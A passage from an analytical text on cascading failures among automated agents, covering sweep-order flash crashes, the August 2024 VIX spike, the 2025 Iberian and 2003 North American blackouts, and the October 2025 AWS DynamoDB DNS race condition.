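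Golub and colleagues classified an event as sweep-initiated if all its trades carried the sweep-order marker, not counting any opening trades priced within the previous second's best prices. By this test, sweep orders initiated 3,488 events, or 68%. Another 5% came from ordinary orders that an exchange had partly routed to a rival exchange with a better price. Once the rival's best price was used up, the first exchange filled the rest from its own book, however poor the prices there. The remaining 28% fitted neither category.

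Johnson and colleagues doubted that a regulatory rule for crashes, such as a restriction on short selling, was simply to blame, because crashes and spikes were about equally common. That argument counts against rules that treat falls differently from rises, but Rule 611 treats them alike, and a sweep order to buy can push a price up just as one to sell can push it down. Golub and colleagues also found similar numbers of each, with 2,760 spikes and 2,380 crashes.

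The second explanation also has gaps. The marker identifies the type of order but not its sender, so 57 marked trades could come from one trader or from several who sold at once. An average event lasted 413 milliseconds, and some traders could respond to a new quote in two or three milliseconds, so programs had ample time to react to one another. In 38% of events, no trade took place at the best price on the public feed. Golub and colleagues take this to mean that somebody had cancelled the order before the feed could show it.

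Sweep orders made up 87% of the trades in these events, far above their 32% share of volume during the 2010 crash. But they may also be partly a symptom, because Wood, Upson and McInish, whose work Golub and colleagues review, found that traders use more of them as waiting orders become scarce. Some events might therefore have happened even if traders had used other types of order. Golub and colleagues also chose the months with the most events, so the 68% may not hold in calmer markets.

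### What high-frequency traders did

Golub and colleagues thought high-frequency traders had probably sent the sweep orders, because the events were so fast and ordinary investors cannot use this order type directly, but they called this speculation. In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (2018), Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues could test this idea better because their data separated high-frequency trading firms' trades from everyone else's. They asked whether these firms supplied liquidity, by taking the other side of trades others wanted to make, or demanded it, by trading against waiting orders.

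On average, the firms absorbed other traders' imbalances by supplying liquidity when a single share moved sharply, but they demanded more liquidity than they supplied when several shares moved at the same time. Brogaard and colleagues found little evidence that the firms had caused the extreme moves. An investigator who looked only at single shares would miss the conditions in which the firms added to the pressure.

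These results do not rule out a role for high-frequency firms in the very short crashes. According to FindKnowDo's *Academic Paper Asserts Benefits of High-Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, an earlier version of the study used Nasdaq data from 2008 and 2009, whereas 59% of the events in Golub's sample happened on the New York Stock Exchange. The findings also depend on how researchers select extreme moves. In *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events*, Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) applied Nanex's definition to 74 Nasdaq shares and called the firms' behaviour in 1.5-second crashes "ambiguous".

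Both explanations could apply, since sweep orders can account for how the price fell in most of Golub's events, and crowding could account for why several programs sent orders at once. A shortage of waiting orders would strengthen either effect, and *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) found that liquidity played the dominant role in such events across different years. The evidence for sweep orders is stronger because it comes from records of individual trades. To find out how often crowding also contributed, researchers would need to know which accounts sent the orders, as Kirilenko and colleagues did for the 2010 crash.

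### How the VIX reached 65.7

The records from the volatility spike of August 2024 were good enough to recompute the disputed value of the VIX. This index measures how much investors expect the S&P 500 to fluctuate over the next 30 days, expressed as a yearly percentage. Cboe, the exchange company that publishes it, calculates a new value about every 15 seconds, including for several hours before the stock market opens.

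On Monday 5 August, Japanese shares fell 12% before the American market opened. The VIX had ended the previous week below 24. *Demystify the Surge in VIX* (Li and Askanazi, 2025) reports that it jumped to 42 within 15 seconds of its first value at 3:15 a.m. New York time and was above 65 by 8:30. It had previously reached such levels only in the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic panic of March 2020. The Risk.net article *Pre-market trades blamed for record Vix surge* puts the peak at 65.7 and the close that afternoon at 38.57.

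Cboe derives the VIX from the prices of options on the S&P 500. A put option gives its owner the right to sell the index at a fixed level, called the strike, so a put with a strike far below the current index works as insurance against a crash. A call is the equivalent right to buy. Market makers quote two prices for each option, a bid at which they will buy and a higher ask at which they will sell. For each expiry date, Cboe's *Volatility Index Methodology* (2025) gives a formula that, without a very small correction, is

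σ² ≈ (2 ÷ T) × the sum over all strikes K of (ΔK ÷ K²) × e^(RT) × Q(K)

Here T is the time to expiry in years, ΔK is the gap between neighbouring strikes, R is the interest rate and Q(K) is the midpoint between the option's bid and ask. The VIX combines the variances for two expiry dates and is 100 times the square root of the result. Because the formula divides by K², a dollar in the price of a put with a strike of 3,500 counted about 2.2 times as much that day as a dollar in the price of an option with a strike near the index's level of about 5,200.

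The formula contains no trades, so the VIX can rise without any. Todorov and Vilkov (2024), in *Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024*, illustrate this with a put that has a bid of 5 cents and an ask of 15, and therefore a midpoint of 10 cents:

| Change in the quotes | Bid | Ask | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 cents | 15 cents | 10 cents |
| Both rise by 5 cents | 10 cents | 20 cents | 15 cents |
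| The ask rises by more than the bid | 10 cents | 30 cents | 20 cents |

In the last row the midpoint has doubled, which can happen without anyone trading the option. Cheap puts are especially prone to this because their bids have almost no room to fall, while market makers can raise the asks as far as they like. If every midpoint doubled, the sum would double and the VIX would rise by about 41%, from 24 to 34. For the VIX to rise from 24 to 65.7, the sum had to reach about 7.5 times its original size.

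### What the Bank for International Settlements found

In an analysis published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Todorov and Vilkov concluded that market makers had probably made the spike worse by raising their asks more than their bids. Puts with strikes below the index accounted for around 86% of the spike. On some of the cheapest puts, the gap between bid and ask rose above 80% of the midpoint, compared with about 25% on other days. But trading in these options before the opening was not much heavier than usual.

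The market makers had reason to be cautious. They had sold many puts over the preceding days, and by Friday's close they owed buyers protection on more than 300,000 contracts. Few traders were active and most of them wanted to buy, so selling more would have left the market makers with risks that were hard to hedge. Once the stock market opened, trading volume surged, bid-ask spreads narrowed and the VIX fell within hours.

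The drop after the opening is an imperfect natural experiment that supports the explanation. The news and the mood could also have changed. The S&P 500 was down nearly 5% before the opening and ended the day down 3%.

Todorov and Vilkov tested other explanations. Exchange-traded funds that trade VIX futures had amplified an earlier spike in February 2018, but their relevant positions were smaller in August 2024. Traders abandoning bets that shares would move independently would have had to buy many index options, but the volume figures showed no such purchases. The figures also weaken Risk.net's explanation that traders rushed to cover bets on low volatility, although a few urgent buyers could still have made market makers raise their quotes.

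The headline of Central Banking's *Vix spike in August not driven by actual volatility* overstates the finding. A bid-ask gap of 80% puts the bid at 60% of the midpoint. If every option had been quoted with that gap and had been worth only its bid, the VIX would still have been about 51 (65.7 × √0.6). The gaps may have been wider at the peak, but the estimate suggests that bids had also risen a great deal. Todorov and Vilkov think market makers raised their bids partly to attract sellers.

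### The real stress of that day

Investors had good reason to be nervous. *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024* (2024), another BIS bulletin, describes how weak American economic data led investors to abandon trades made with borrowed money. Many had borrowed cheaply in yen to invest in other currencies, and these trades were worth very roughly $250 billion. As prices moved against them, lenders and exchanges demanded more collateral, which forced further sales and created a feedback loop between investors, regardless of what the VIX showed.

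Other measures rose much less. VIX futures, which are contracts on the VIX's later value, stayed below 35 all morning. *The VIX Index Decomposition* (Tom, 2025) shows that the volatility implied by options with strike prices near the S&P 500's level rose from about 19 on Friday to 29 at Monday's close. People traded 4.5 million S&P 500 options that day, the second-highest number on record according to Cboe (2024).

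The VIX's close can be used to roughly separate the genuine part of the spike from the artificial part. Of the rise of about 42 points, about 15 remained at the end of the day, when many people were trading and quotes were more reliable. The other 27 had disappeared, and most of them probably came from the thin market before the opening. Some real fear may also have faded during the day, so 27 points is an upper estimate of the artificial part. Futures prices can't show how much of the spike was artificial, because traders who expected it to pass would have kept futures prices low even if it was genuine.

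Cboe accepted that thin trading had played a role in the index's surge but considered the surge justified by the panic, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street's Fear Gauge Spike Isn't That Surprising in Panicked Market* (2024). In Global Trading's *CBOE hits back at BIS VIX criticisms*, Cboe's Rob Hocking argued that when there are no trades, quotes are the next best evidence, because market makers commit to trade at them. Tom, also of Cboe, says the index followed its published method exactly.

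That is compatible with a measurement artifact, which can occur even when the calculation is correct. Cboe itself warns that wider quotes can produce a value that reflects the quotes accurately but may not reflect expected volatility. Cboe earns money from VIX futures and options, and Cboe's John Hiatt told Global Trading that different weights would make these products harder to trade.

### Checking the measurement before explaining the event

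An investigator should first find out what the 65.7 reading measures and whether it can be reproduced from the original records. Anyone who took it at face value would have looked for the cause of a panic as severe as that of March 2020. Li and Askanazi made these checks in an SEC working paper. They collected the option quotes for that morning, applied Cboe's published rules every 15 seconds and obtained a series close to the official one, except for an unexplained gap around 5 a.m.

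The former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers had suggested that the VIX rose artificially because the calculation included more rarely traded options than usual. Cboe leaves out options without a bid, and after two consecutive strikes without one, it also leaves out all options further from the S&P 500's level. New bids on very cheap puts can therefore bring more of them into the calculation. On 5 August the range of included strikes did extend much lower. But when Li and Askanazi recalculated the VIX for that morning without puts with strikes below 2,800, it fell by at most six points. Most of the rise came from higher midpoints between bid and ask prices. The midpoint of the put with a strike of 3,500, for example, went from $0.70 on Friday to $50.25 on Monday at 8:37 a.m.

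The recalculation also showed sudden falls missing from the published VIX, which therefore looked steadier than the quotes behind it. Before the opening, Cboe repeats the last accepted value for up to five minutes if a new one is at least half a point lower, but it does not filter rises. Li and Askanazi counted 262 times that morning when this filter would have replaced a lower value. In one case, market makers briefly withdrew their bids on a range of puts, and the calculated value fell to 34.58 while the filter kept the published index at 48.34.

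Todorov and Vilkov point out that a higher VIX can affect other markets through collateral requirements and general sentiment. A spike that is an artifact can therefore still trigger a real interaction between automated agents, so an investigator needs to know which people or systems were using the VIX while it was wrong.

A similar check for the very short share crashes is to compare prices on the exchange where the crash happened with the best prices across all exchanges. Golub and colleagues found that the average gap between the best buying and selling prices on the affected exchange grew from 0.46% in the minute before an event to 1.32% in the minute after, while the gap across all exchanges grew from 0.24% to 0.58%. The disturbance spread to the wider market, but prices from the affected exchange alone would overstate its effect on traders who could use other exchanges.

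## The Iberian blackout of April 2025 and the 2003 North American blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. In some regions of Spain, the outage lasted as long as 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The Government of Spain (2025) presented its committee's report on 17 June. Red Eléctrica, the company that runs Spain's transmission grid, published its own analysis the next day. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, which released a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026.

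A power grid contains thousands of very simple agents, such as protection relays. Each relay measures the voltage or current at one point and disconnects equipment when the reading passes a limit, regardless of what other relays are doing.

### Frequency, voltage and reactive power

A grid operator has to hold frequency and voltage steady. Frequency is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, 50 in Europe. It falls when consumers take more power than plants generate, and it is practically the same everywhere on a connected grid. Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives the current, differs from place to place and depends largely on reactive power.

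Reactive power, measured in megavars (Mvar), is the back-and-forth flow of energy that lines and motors store in electric and magnetic fields and return a fraction of a second later. It does no useful work, but a surplus in one area raises the voltage there and a shortage lowers it. A high-voltage line that carries little current adds reactive power to the grid, while a heavily loaded one absorbs it. Voltage therefore tends to be high on mild, sunny days, when people use little electricity and solar panels near their homes supply much of it. To lower the voltage, operators connect reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, or have power plants absorb more.

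High voltage can damage equipment, so relays disconnect a plant when its voltage gets too high. In Spain, these disconnections raised the voltage at other plants. Shortly before the collapse, a group of plants near Granada was generating 355 megawatts (MW) and absorbing 165 megavars (Mvar) of reactive power, according to the Government of Spain. When their shared transformer disconnected, the 165 Mvar stayed in the grid, and the lines that had carried the plants' output added more reactive power because they were carrying less load. Both effects brought other plants closer to the voltage at which their relays would disconnect them.

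### Oscillations and the operator's response

Voltages had been unsteady for days before the blackout. On 22 April, voltage swings disconnected ten railway substations and an oil refinery in Cartagena, as Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren describe. On 28 April the voltage became unsteady at about 9:00, and the swings grew from 10:30. Over the next forty minutes the voltage rose while solar plants suddenly cut their output. The government's committee found no change in the weather to explain the cut. It thought prices were the most plausible reason, because they had just turned negative and plants gained by generating less. If so, many producers reacted to the same signal at once.

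The grid also began to oscillate. Generators in different regions sped up and slowed down relative to one another, so power and frequency rose and fell rhythmically. Five small oscillations occurred before noon. Red Eléctrica connected three lines that it had kept out of service, because oscillations die out faster in a more tightly connected grid.

A stronger and faster oscillation began at 12:03 and lasted almost five minutes. At two substations in Extremadura, the voltage swung by more than 30 kilovolts (kV) on a grid with a nominal voltage of 400 kV. The committee concluded that this oscillation started inside the peninsula, and it found one solar plant in Badajoz whose output was swinging by about 70% while similar plants nearby held steady. The plant's output could also have swung in response to the oscillation, but the contrast with its neighbours points to something specific to that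 plant. Another oscillation followed at 12:19, in a familiar pattern in which Iberia swings against the centre of Europe.

Red Eléctrica followed a protocol it had agreed with its French counterpart. It reduced exports to France to 1,000 MW, fixed the direct-current cable between the countries at a constant export and connected seven more lines. The oscillations died down, but each line now carried less power, so the voltage rose. Red Eléctrica had also disconnected eight shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and it connected only five between 12:26 and 12:28. It asked a thermal plant in the south to start up and help control the voltage, but the plant needed an hour and a half to do so.

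### Ninety seconds

At 12:30 the voltage was between 410 and 420 kV and falling. The times below come from the committee's report, Power Magazine, and ENTSO-E's slides for journalists, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise across the grid, by 15 kV in 57 seconds at one substation |
| 12:32:57 | The transformer near Granada disconnects 355 MW |
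| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:18 | One substation reaches 443.8 kV, more than plants have to withstand |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current cable to France stops |
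| 12:33:30 | No voltage is left on the Spanish mainland grid |

The initial disturbance was modest, totalling about 4% of Spanish demand at the time. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones lost another 208 MW for reasons the panel could not fully establish. Local networks also drew about 317 MW more from the main grid, partly because rooftop solar had switched off.

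The disconnections came faster and faster, which is good evidence that the loop of rising voltage and disconnecting plants was strong enough to sustain itself. Nineteen seconds passed between the first large loss and the second, but only 1.3 seconds between the second and the third. Dozens more followed in the next five seconds. High voltage had also disconnected equipment on 22 April, but those disconnections died out.

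The automatic defences worked as designed but did not help. They disconnect customers when frequency falls, which is the right response to a shortage of generation. In this case, disconnecting customers further reduced the load on the lines, and the committee thinks it may have raised the voltage.

Many of the first disconnections happened too early. At Granada the relay reacted to high voltage on the generators' side of the transformer, while the voltage on the transmission grid was still below its limit of 435 kV, according to Red Eléctrica's figures. The panel found other plants with relays set below the required threshold, or without the delay that would have prevented disconnection during a brief peak. These wrong settings helped start the chain reaction, but after 12:33:18 the voltage was above what plants must withstand, so correctly set relays would have disconnected their plants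 too.

Some plant owners had no fault recordings, so the panel could not find out why their plants had disconnected, according to the final report quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026). Many clocks also disagreed by more than the time between events. The government's committee depended on information that companies gave voluntarily. It asked 67 companies for permission to publish their data, and one agreed.

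### Where the blame went

A cyberattack was an early suspicion. More than 75 people examined the systems of Red Eléctrica, the control centres and the plants, and found no sign of one. Their search was weaker at companies that did not collect all their activity logs, but voltage measurements explain the sequence of events without an attacker. News reports on the day of the blackout mentioned a rare atmospheric phenomenon. That explanation was soon dropped too, because the day was mild and wind and solar output were normal for the season.

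The argument over solar power went on for longer. According to Euronews (2026), the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants. The technical argument is that solar panels lack the inertia of heavy spinning generators, which slows changes in frequency. But frequency did not reach dangerous levels until high voltage had already disconnected a great deal of generation. The panel also simulated the event with much more inertia and found that Iberia would still have lost synchronism, as quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

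The final report lists the way renewable plants handled reactive power among the causes of the blackout. The rules made the plants run that way, and the same plants could have helped to hold the voltage down. According to The Sun (Malaysia), ENTSO-E's Damian Cortinas said after the earlier factual report that Spain's growing reliance on renewables had played no role, but that claim is too strong if taken literally.

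Electricity companies blamed Red Eléctrica's planning. Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten thermal plants to control voltage on 28 April. One of them, in the south-west, reported a breakdown the evening before, and Red Eléctrica did not replace it for the middle of the day. Marina Serrano of Aelec, the large utilities' association, was still making this case in June 2026. In Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), she points out that on the day of the blackout Red Eléctrica ran the grid with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from plants with heavy spinning generators.

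Red Eléctrica blamed the generators in *The SO presents its report* (2025). The company argues that it made its usual calculations assuming that every plant would follow the rules, and that the plants required to control voltage absorbed too little reactive power. The committee found some support for this. One plant in the south behaved visibly differently from the others and from its own response in an earlier episode. The panel found that several large generators had met their required values less than 75% of the time. However, the rule did not specify how quickly a plant had to react, and plants paid no penalty for falling short.

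The but-for test cannot settle this dispute. The grid needed more reactive power absorption, which could have come from an extra plant or from better performance by the plants already running. The committee left open both possibilities, as well as a combination of the two.

### The fixed power factor rule

Agora Energiewende explains that under Royal Decree 413/2014, Spanish wind and solar plants could give the grid only limited voltage support, at a fixed power factor. A plant operating this way keeps its reactive power in a constant ratio to its output. If it absorbs 20 Mvar while generating 100 MW, it absorbs only 10 Mvar when its output drops to 50 MW, even if the voltage is rising and the grid needs it to absorb more. When the large renewable plants cut their output by 500 MW after 12:32, their absorption also fell.

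The rule is the clearest infrastructure artifact in the case. According to the committee, renewable plants had been technically able to respond to voltage for years, but the regulations neither required nor allowed it. UKERC, a British energy research centre, adds that Red Eléctrica had identified the problem and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. But the rule had been in force for more than ten years without a collapse, so other conditions must also have contributed to the blackout.

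One of these was the narrow margin between the highest voltage Spain allowed on its grid and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV grids below 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV. Its plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age.

### What the final report concluded

The panel concluded that the blackout "resulted from a combination of many interacting factors", as ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* puts it. On its own, such a conclusion gives an engineer little to work with. The investigators' estimates of what would have happened under other conditions are more useful:

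| Change | Estimated result | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Much more inertia | Iberia still falls out of step with Europe | The panel, by simulation |
| Twice the connection capacity to other countries | The blackout still happens | Cortinas |
| A direct-current cable not fixed on export | The fall in frequency slows, but the collapse probably still follows | The government's committee |
| Larger reserves for absorbing reactive power | The chain of disconnections could have been prevented | The panel, by simulation |

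The panel stated that it was not assigning liability to anyone. Red Eléctrica (2026) nevertheless announced that the findings confirmed its own analysis, which concluded that the company had not failed. That is a selective reading, because the causes the panel identified include reactors that Red Eléctrica's staff had to switch by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. The utilities could object that the panel consisted of grid operators and regulators, with nobody from a generating company, though its leaders were operators from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout had not affected.

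The panel's recommendations are all voluntary, and PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* ties 13 of them directly to root causes. Generators should respond to voltage wherever possible instead of holding a fixed power factor, and reactors should switch automatically. Spain should keep its main grid between 380 and 420 kV. Grid operators should check plants' relay settings and investigate unexpected disconnections on ordinary days, before a wrong setting can contribute to a larger incident. The panel also wants a permanent arrangement for sharing data in future investigations, because negotiating access had delayed its work.

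On 12 June 2025, five days before the committee's report came out, Spain updated Operational Procedure 7.4 so that renewable plants could take part in voltage control, according to Strategic Energy Europe. As with the ban on stub quotes after the 2010 crash, the authorities could fix the most obvious flaw in the rules before anyone had finished explaining the event.

Legal responsibility is taking longer to settle. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported that the CNMC, Spain's energy and competition regulator, expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last. Its first proposed fines, in December 2026, are for minor infringements with a maximum of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Only three cases fall into the most serious class. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene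 cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) lists Red Eléctrica's parent company Redeia and the utility Iberdrola, which are on opposing sides of the dispute, among them.

### August 2003: trees, an alarm and a relay

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. A joint US-Canada task force investigated and published its final report in April 2004. In this blackout, the feedback loop came from overloaded lines. When one line disconnects, its current moves to the others, which heat up, sag and may disconnect in turn.

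The 2003 blackout began in Ohio, in the area served by the utility FirstEnergy. Shortly after 2:14 p.m., the alarm program in its control room stopped working, and the operators did not notice. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of its main lines sagged into trees that the company had let grow too tall, though none of the lines was carrying more than its rated load. Without alarms, the operators did not understand what was happening and took no effective action. Just before 4:06, a relay on another line, Sammis–Star, responded to heavy current and low voltage as if there were a short circuit and disconnected the line, which had no fault. Within minutes, the failures spread across several states and into Canada.

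The task force named the untrimmed trees and FirstEnergy's poor awareness of its own grid among the causes, and it traced part of the spread to relay settings like the one on the Sammis–Star line. It also estimated that the blackout would probably not have spread if operators had cut off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line disconnected. The explanation was specific enough to show who could fix each problem. FirstEnergy could trim trees and repair software, and relay engineers could change settings.

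### Explaining one blackout and explaining how often they happen

Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras, David Newman and colleagues studied 15 years of North American blackout records in a series of papers that includes *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (2007). They found that large blackouts were much more common than they would be if failures occurred independently, and that blackout sizes roughly followed a power law.

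One of their simpler models shows how heavy loading can produce this. Suppose each failure causes, on average, λ further failures. If λ is below 1, the average cascade contains 1 ÷ (1 − λ) failures. As λ rises, the chance of a very large cascade grows much faster than the average size. The last column below is calculated using a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the standard distribution for counts of rare events, for the number of further failures each failure causes.

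| λ | Average failures per cascade | Chance of at least 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Less than one in a billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | About 2% |
| 0.99 | 100 | About 7% |

When lines run close to their limits, each failure is more likely to overload something else, so λ rises. An operator who watches only the average might see a moderate change between the first two rows, even though the risk of a huge blackout grows more than ten-million-fold.

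The researchers also built a model of how a grid develops over decades. As demand grows, it uses up spare capacity. After each blackout, engineers strengthen the lines that failed, which lets demand grow again. In the simulations, the grid settles close to the point where large cascades become likely. Some measures that prevent small blackouts make large ones more frequent in the long run, because they let the grid run closer to its limits.

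This is consistent with the task force's report, which explains why a blackout happened on 14 August and why it began in Ohio. The models cannot explain either, but they do explain why a grid run in this way will have a large blackout every so often, whether it starts with a tree, a storm or a faulty switch. Investigators can test the report's explanation against the logs and simulations of a single afternoon, but testing the models' explanation takes a long series of blackouts. Since very large ones are rare, estimates of their frequency are uncertain even after decades.

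The Iberian blackout only partly fits the models. Their long-term simulation tracks overloaded lines and leaves out voltage, whereas Spain's lines were carrying too little power. The general idea still applies if it is framed as the margin before the next disconnection. Spain had very little margin at high voltage, so a modest disturbance could spread far. According to Power Magazine, the panel also found causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe, which suggests that more than one grid has this weakness. UKERC estimates that one or two major outages happen worldwide in an average year, across grids with all kinds of power plants.

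An investigator needs to consider both the specific faults behind a blackout and the general tendency of complex systems to fail. That tendency does not excuse a utility that left its trees untrimmed, though trimming them is not evidence that the next large blackout is less likely. If Spain's solar plants now respond to voltage and its shunt reactors switch automatically, a repeat of 28 April should be much less likely. Whether large blackouts of all kinds become rarer will depend partly on whether operators keep the added safety margin or use it up by running the grid closer to its limits.

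## The Amazon and Cloudflare outages of late 2025

A cloud company can investigate its own outage faster than experts could investigate the Iberian blackout, because it owns most of the equipment involved and keeps the logs. The blackout experts had to ask dozens of companies for records. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had an outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 that disrupted Signal, Slack, Zoom and thousands of other services. AWS released a detailed explanation three days later, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had an outage on 18 November and explained it the same day.

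In the meantime, people guessed at causes. Their guesses about the AWS outage included rogue AI and an "internet kill switch", according to The Friday Deploy's *Demystifying the postmortem from Monday's AWS outage*. The cause was a much simpler kind of automated agent.

### How DynamoDB lost its address

The AWS outage began in northern Virginia with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which converts names into numeric addresses. Without an address, a program cannot connect, even if the database is working.

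AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the company keeps these directory entries current. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a plan that lists the load balancers (machines that distribute requests among servers) and how much traffic each should get. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans. Each copy goes through DynamoDB's names and replaces the old plan for each name with a new one. One Enactor could do all the work, but AWS runs three in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails.

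At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, two of the Enactors got in each other's way:

1. The first Enactor checks that its plan is newer than the one in use and starts to apply it.
2. It has to retry its update for several names and falls far behind.
3. The Planner writes many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applies one of them to every name.
4. The second Enactor starts its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
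5. The first Enactor, still relying on its earlier check, applies its old plan to DynamoDB's main name in the region and overwrites the newer one.
6. The clean-up deletes this old plan, and all the addresses under that name disappear.

The first Enactor was late because it was competing with the others for a lock. In a talk automatically transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team explained that an Enactor needs this lock before it can change a name's records, and that it waits and tries again if another Enactor holds it. Normally the Enactors fail to get the lock about equally often. This time one of them failed several times in a row, and its plan became much older than the engineers had ever considered.

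AWS does not say how many attempts failed. If an Enactor had an even chance of getting the lock on each attempt, it would fail ten times in a row in about one of every thousand sets of ten attempts (1 ÷ 2¹⁰). The system runs constantly in every AWS region, so such a streak should eventually occur.

The next update should have filled the empty entry quickly. But each update also had to save a link to the plan it was replacing, so that operators could return to it, and that plan no longer existed. The code could not handle the missing plan, so every update failed. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m. One alarm pointed directly to the cause, but it was lost among hundreds of others, and many of the team's repair tools depended on a working Enactor. The engineers had to restore the addresses by hand, and the addresses were back at 2:25 a.m.

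### Both an interaction and a bug

AWS describes the failure as an "unlikely interaction" between two Enactors and also as a "latent defect". Both descriptions are accurate. An Enactor working alone would not have overwritten a newer plan with an old one, and its clean-up would not have reached the plan in use. The outage needed two Enactors, one of them late because it kept giving way to others, so it was an emergent interaction as defined earlier. But AWS's description also implies that several changes to the system would have prevented the outage or made it much shorter:

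| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Only one Enactor runs | The old plan never overwrites a newer one, but updates stop if the Enactor fails |
| The late Enactor repeats its check as it writes | It drops the old plan |
| The clean-up skips any plan in use | The addresses are out of date until the next update |
| The update code can handle a missing earlier plan | The addresses disappear but soon come back |

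Outsiders soon reproduced the failure in simplified models. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, used a program that tries every order in which several processes can take their steps. In one of these orders, an Enactor applies plan 4 and begins its clean-up, another then applies plan 3, and the first deletes plan 3. The failure disappears if each Enactor completes its critical steps without interruption. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes a second model, based on the first. The failure did not occur when each Enactor did its work in a single step, but it did when the work was split into three steps that could overlap with another Enactor's.

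Both models rely on AWS's published description, so they show that the sequence is possible but not that it happened. AWS had its logs, and it built its own formal model after the outage. Howard said this model confirmed that the original design was correct and that the code had drifted from it in small details. This is a good reason to blame the bug more than the interaction, because enactors working at different speeds were safe under the original design until the code departed from it.

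Whether the outage was labelled an agent interaction or an ordinary fault also mattered less than it did after the Flash Crash, because one company owned all the agents involved and nobody else could be blamed for the interaction. AWS had tested a fix by 22 October, and the automation was running again in every region by 28 October.

### Why the outage lasted another twelve hours

AWS says the outage ended at 2:20 p.m. on 20 October, almost twelve hours after the addresses came back. Much of the delay came from EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. One of its management systems holds a lease on each physical server, a time-limited claim that it renews every few minutes by checking the server's state. These checks need DynamoDB. While the database was unreachable, leases gradually expired, and EC2 could not start new virtual servers on machines without one. Virtual servers already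 running were not affected.

At 2:25 a.m. the management system began to renew leases across the region, but there were so many that attempts timed out, and each failed attempt added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The engineers had no established procedure for it and tried several remedies. At 4:14 they limited incoming work and began to restart the management system's machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again.

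This was a metastable failure by the definition in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, because it persisted after its trigger had gone. In the week of the outage, Aleksey Charapko, who worked on Huang and colleagues' study of such failures, told Payette (2025), in *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage*, that he would not be surprised if metastable failure was partly to blame. AWS's timeline is stronger evidence. For 109 minutes after the database became available again, the management system did not recover. It recovered 74 minutes after engineers began clearing the queues. The engineers also reduced incoming work, so the timeline does not show which measure helped more.

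The lease failure resembles the retry storms described earlier, in which repeated requests keep a service overloaded. An example from Huang and colleagues shows how large the overload can be once the trigger has gone. A service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Then a background task takes up part of its capacity:

| Stage | Capacity per second | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
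| Normal operation | 1,000 | 700 |
| A background task slows the service | 600 | 700 |
| Clients repeat their requests | 600 | 1,400 |
| The background task ends | 1,000 | 1,400 |

In the last row, customer demand is no higher than it was at the start, but the service still receives 400 requests a second more than it can handle. Farahbakhsh and colleagues point out that it also wastes some of its capacity on repeats of requests it has already answered.

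Huang and colleagues also calculate when a service is safe. If clients send each request no more than twice, repeats can at most double the load. A service with a capacity of 1,000 will then always recover if its normal demand is below 500 (1,000 ÷ 2). With a normal demand of 700, the service recovers if engineers remove the trigger before repeats have multiplied the load by about 1.43 (1,000 ÷ 700).

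If engineers act too late, they have to cut demand below 500 or raise capacity above 1,400. Cutting demand from 700 to 600 might achieve nothing, because repeats could still bring the load to 1,200. Engineers reduced the load in more than half of the failures that Huang and colleagues studied, but it is hard to know how much to cut without understanding the loop. If clients can repeat requests without limit, no level of demand is completely safe. Companies still run services above the safe level because it is more efficient. In this example, staying below it would leave more than half of the capacity idle.

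Other delays that morning had different causes. Once EC2 could start virtual servers again, the system that sends them their network settings had a large backlog. A backlog can clear without anyone breaking a loop, as long as work arrives more slowly than the system processes it. AWS's engineers reduced the load, and the delays ended by 10:36 a.m.

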